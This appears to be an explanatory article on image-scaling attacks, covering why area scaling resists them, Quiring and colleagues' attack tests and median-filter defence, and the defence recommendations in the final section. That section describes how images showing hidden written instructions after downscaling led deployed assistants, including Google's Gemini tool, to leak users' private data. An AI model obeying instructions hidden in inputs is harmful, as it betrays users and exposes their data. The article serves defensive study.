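Suppose a block in the cat picture has a brightness of 0.3 and the corresponding pixel in the dog picture has a brightness of 0.7. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker changes one pixel out of 100 by 0.4. With area scaling, the attacker has to raise the average of the block by 0.4, either by raising all 100 pixels by that much or by turning at least 57 completely white. Either way, the full-size block becomes visibly brighter. The smallest ℓ2 change to the block is ten times as large as with nearest-neighbour scaling.

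The same applies to every block, so the full-size picture, averaged over small areas, must match the dog's brightness and colours throughout. Anyone who looks at it from a distance will see a dog. The attacker can still make the small picture show a dog, but averaging prevents them from hiding the dog in the large one.

A low-pass filter works here because the attacker wants a large change in the network's input. Ordinary adversarial perturbations need only a small change, which passes through area scaling if it is low-frequency. Attacks that target the resizing and the network together, such as the one in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, can therefore still defeat scaling defences.

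### Tests with informed attackers

Quiring and colleagues examined three widely used image libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed-width windows for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Pillow widened its windows as the shrink factor increased, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. Area scaling was safe in all three.

They then made attack images from ImageNet photographs and showed some to 36 people. The participants missed most of the hidden pictures in attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow when the shrink factor was above 5, but they always noticed them in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

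Quiring and colleagues designed new attacks on the safer methods, using full knowledge of the defence. Each attack had to both make the network predict the target class and leave the original photograph looking normal.

| Scaling method | Attack | Network sees target class | Full-size picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | Change two pixels freely and nearby ones by at most 10/255 | 0% | – |
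| Pillow, bicubic | The same | 0.8% | Hidden picture obvious |
| Area scaling | Change all pixels in each block slightly | 100% | Original largely overwritten |
| Area scaling | Change as few pixels as possible | 100% | About half the pixels changed in most images |

The attacks on area scaling typically changed each value by around 95/255 to 120/255, far too much to hide. Even when the attacker could choose the original photograph that best matched the target, the picture they were trying to hide was visible every time. These tests can't rule out every better attack, but their results are consistent with the calculation above, which doesn't depend on a particular attack.

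Area scaling can leave faint traces of the hidden picture, and the network sometimes misclassifies the result. To avoid this, Quiring and colleagues built a filter that changes only the pixels the scaling method will read, replacing each with the median of its neighbours that the method won't read. This works because the defender knows which few pixels the attacker needs. With this filter in front of vulnerable scaling methods, the network recovered its original prediction on at least 99.6% of attack images. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change about 40% of the pixels around each pixel the method reads before the attack began to work, and changes to only 20% were clearly visible.

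### Hidden instructions in deployed systems

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also found that turning on anti-aliasing made these attacks ineffective, but that several programs left it off by default.

Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits found the weakness in deployed AI products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool and Google Assistant. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after the system shrinks them. In some cases, the system followed the instructions and sent the user's private data to the attacker.

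Hidden text may be harder to stop than a hidden photograph. An attacker has to change most of the picture to turn a cat into a dog, but a model might be able to read small, faint lettering that a person overlooks. Averaging would preserve such lettering if it were large enough to stay legible after the image is shrunk.

According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the exact picture the model receives and limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. It also recommends asking users to confirm sensitive actions, which can help even when the instructions in the image were readable at full size and nobody noticed them.
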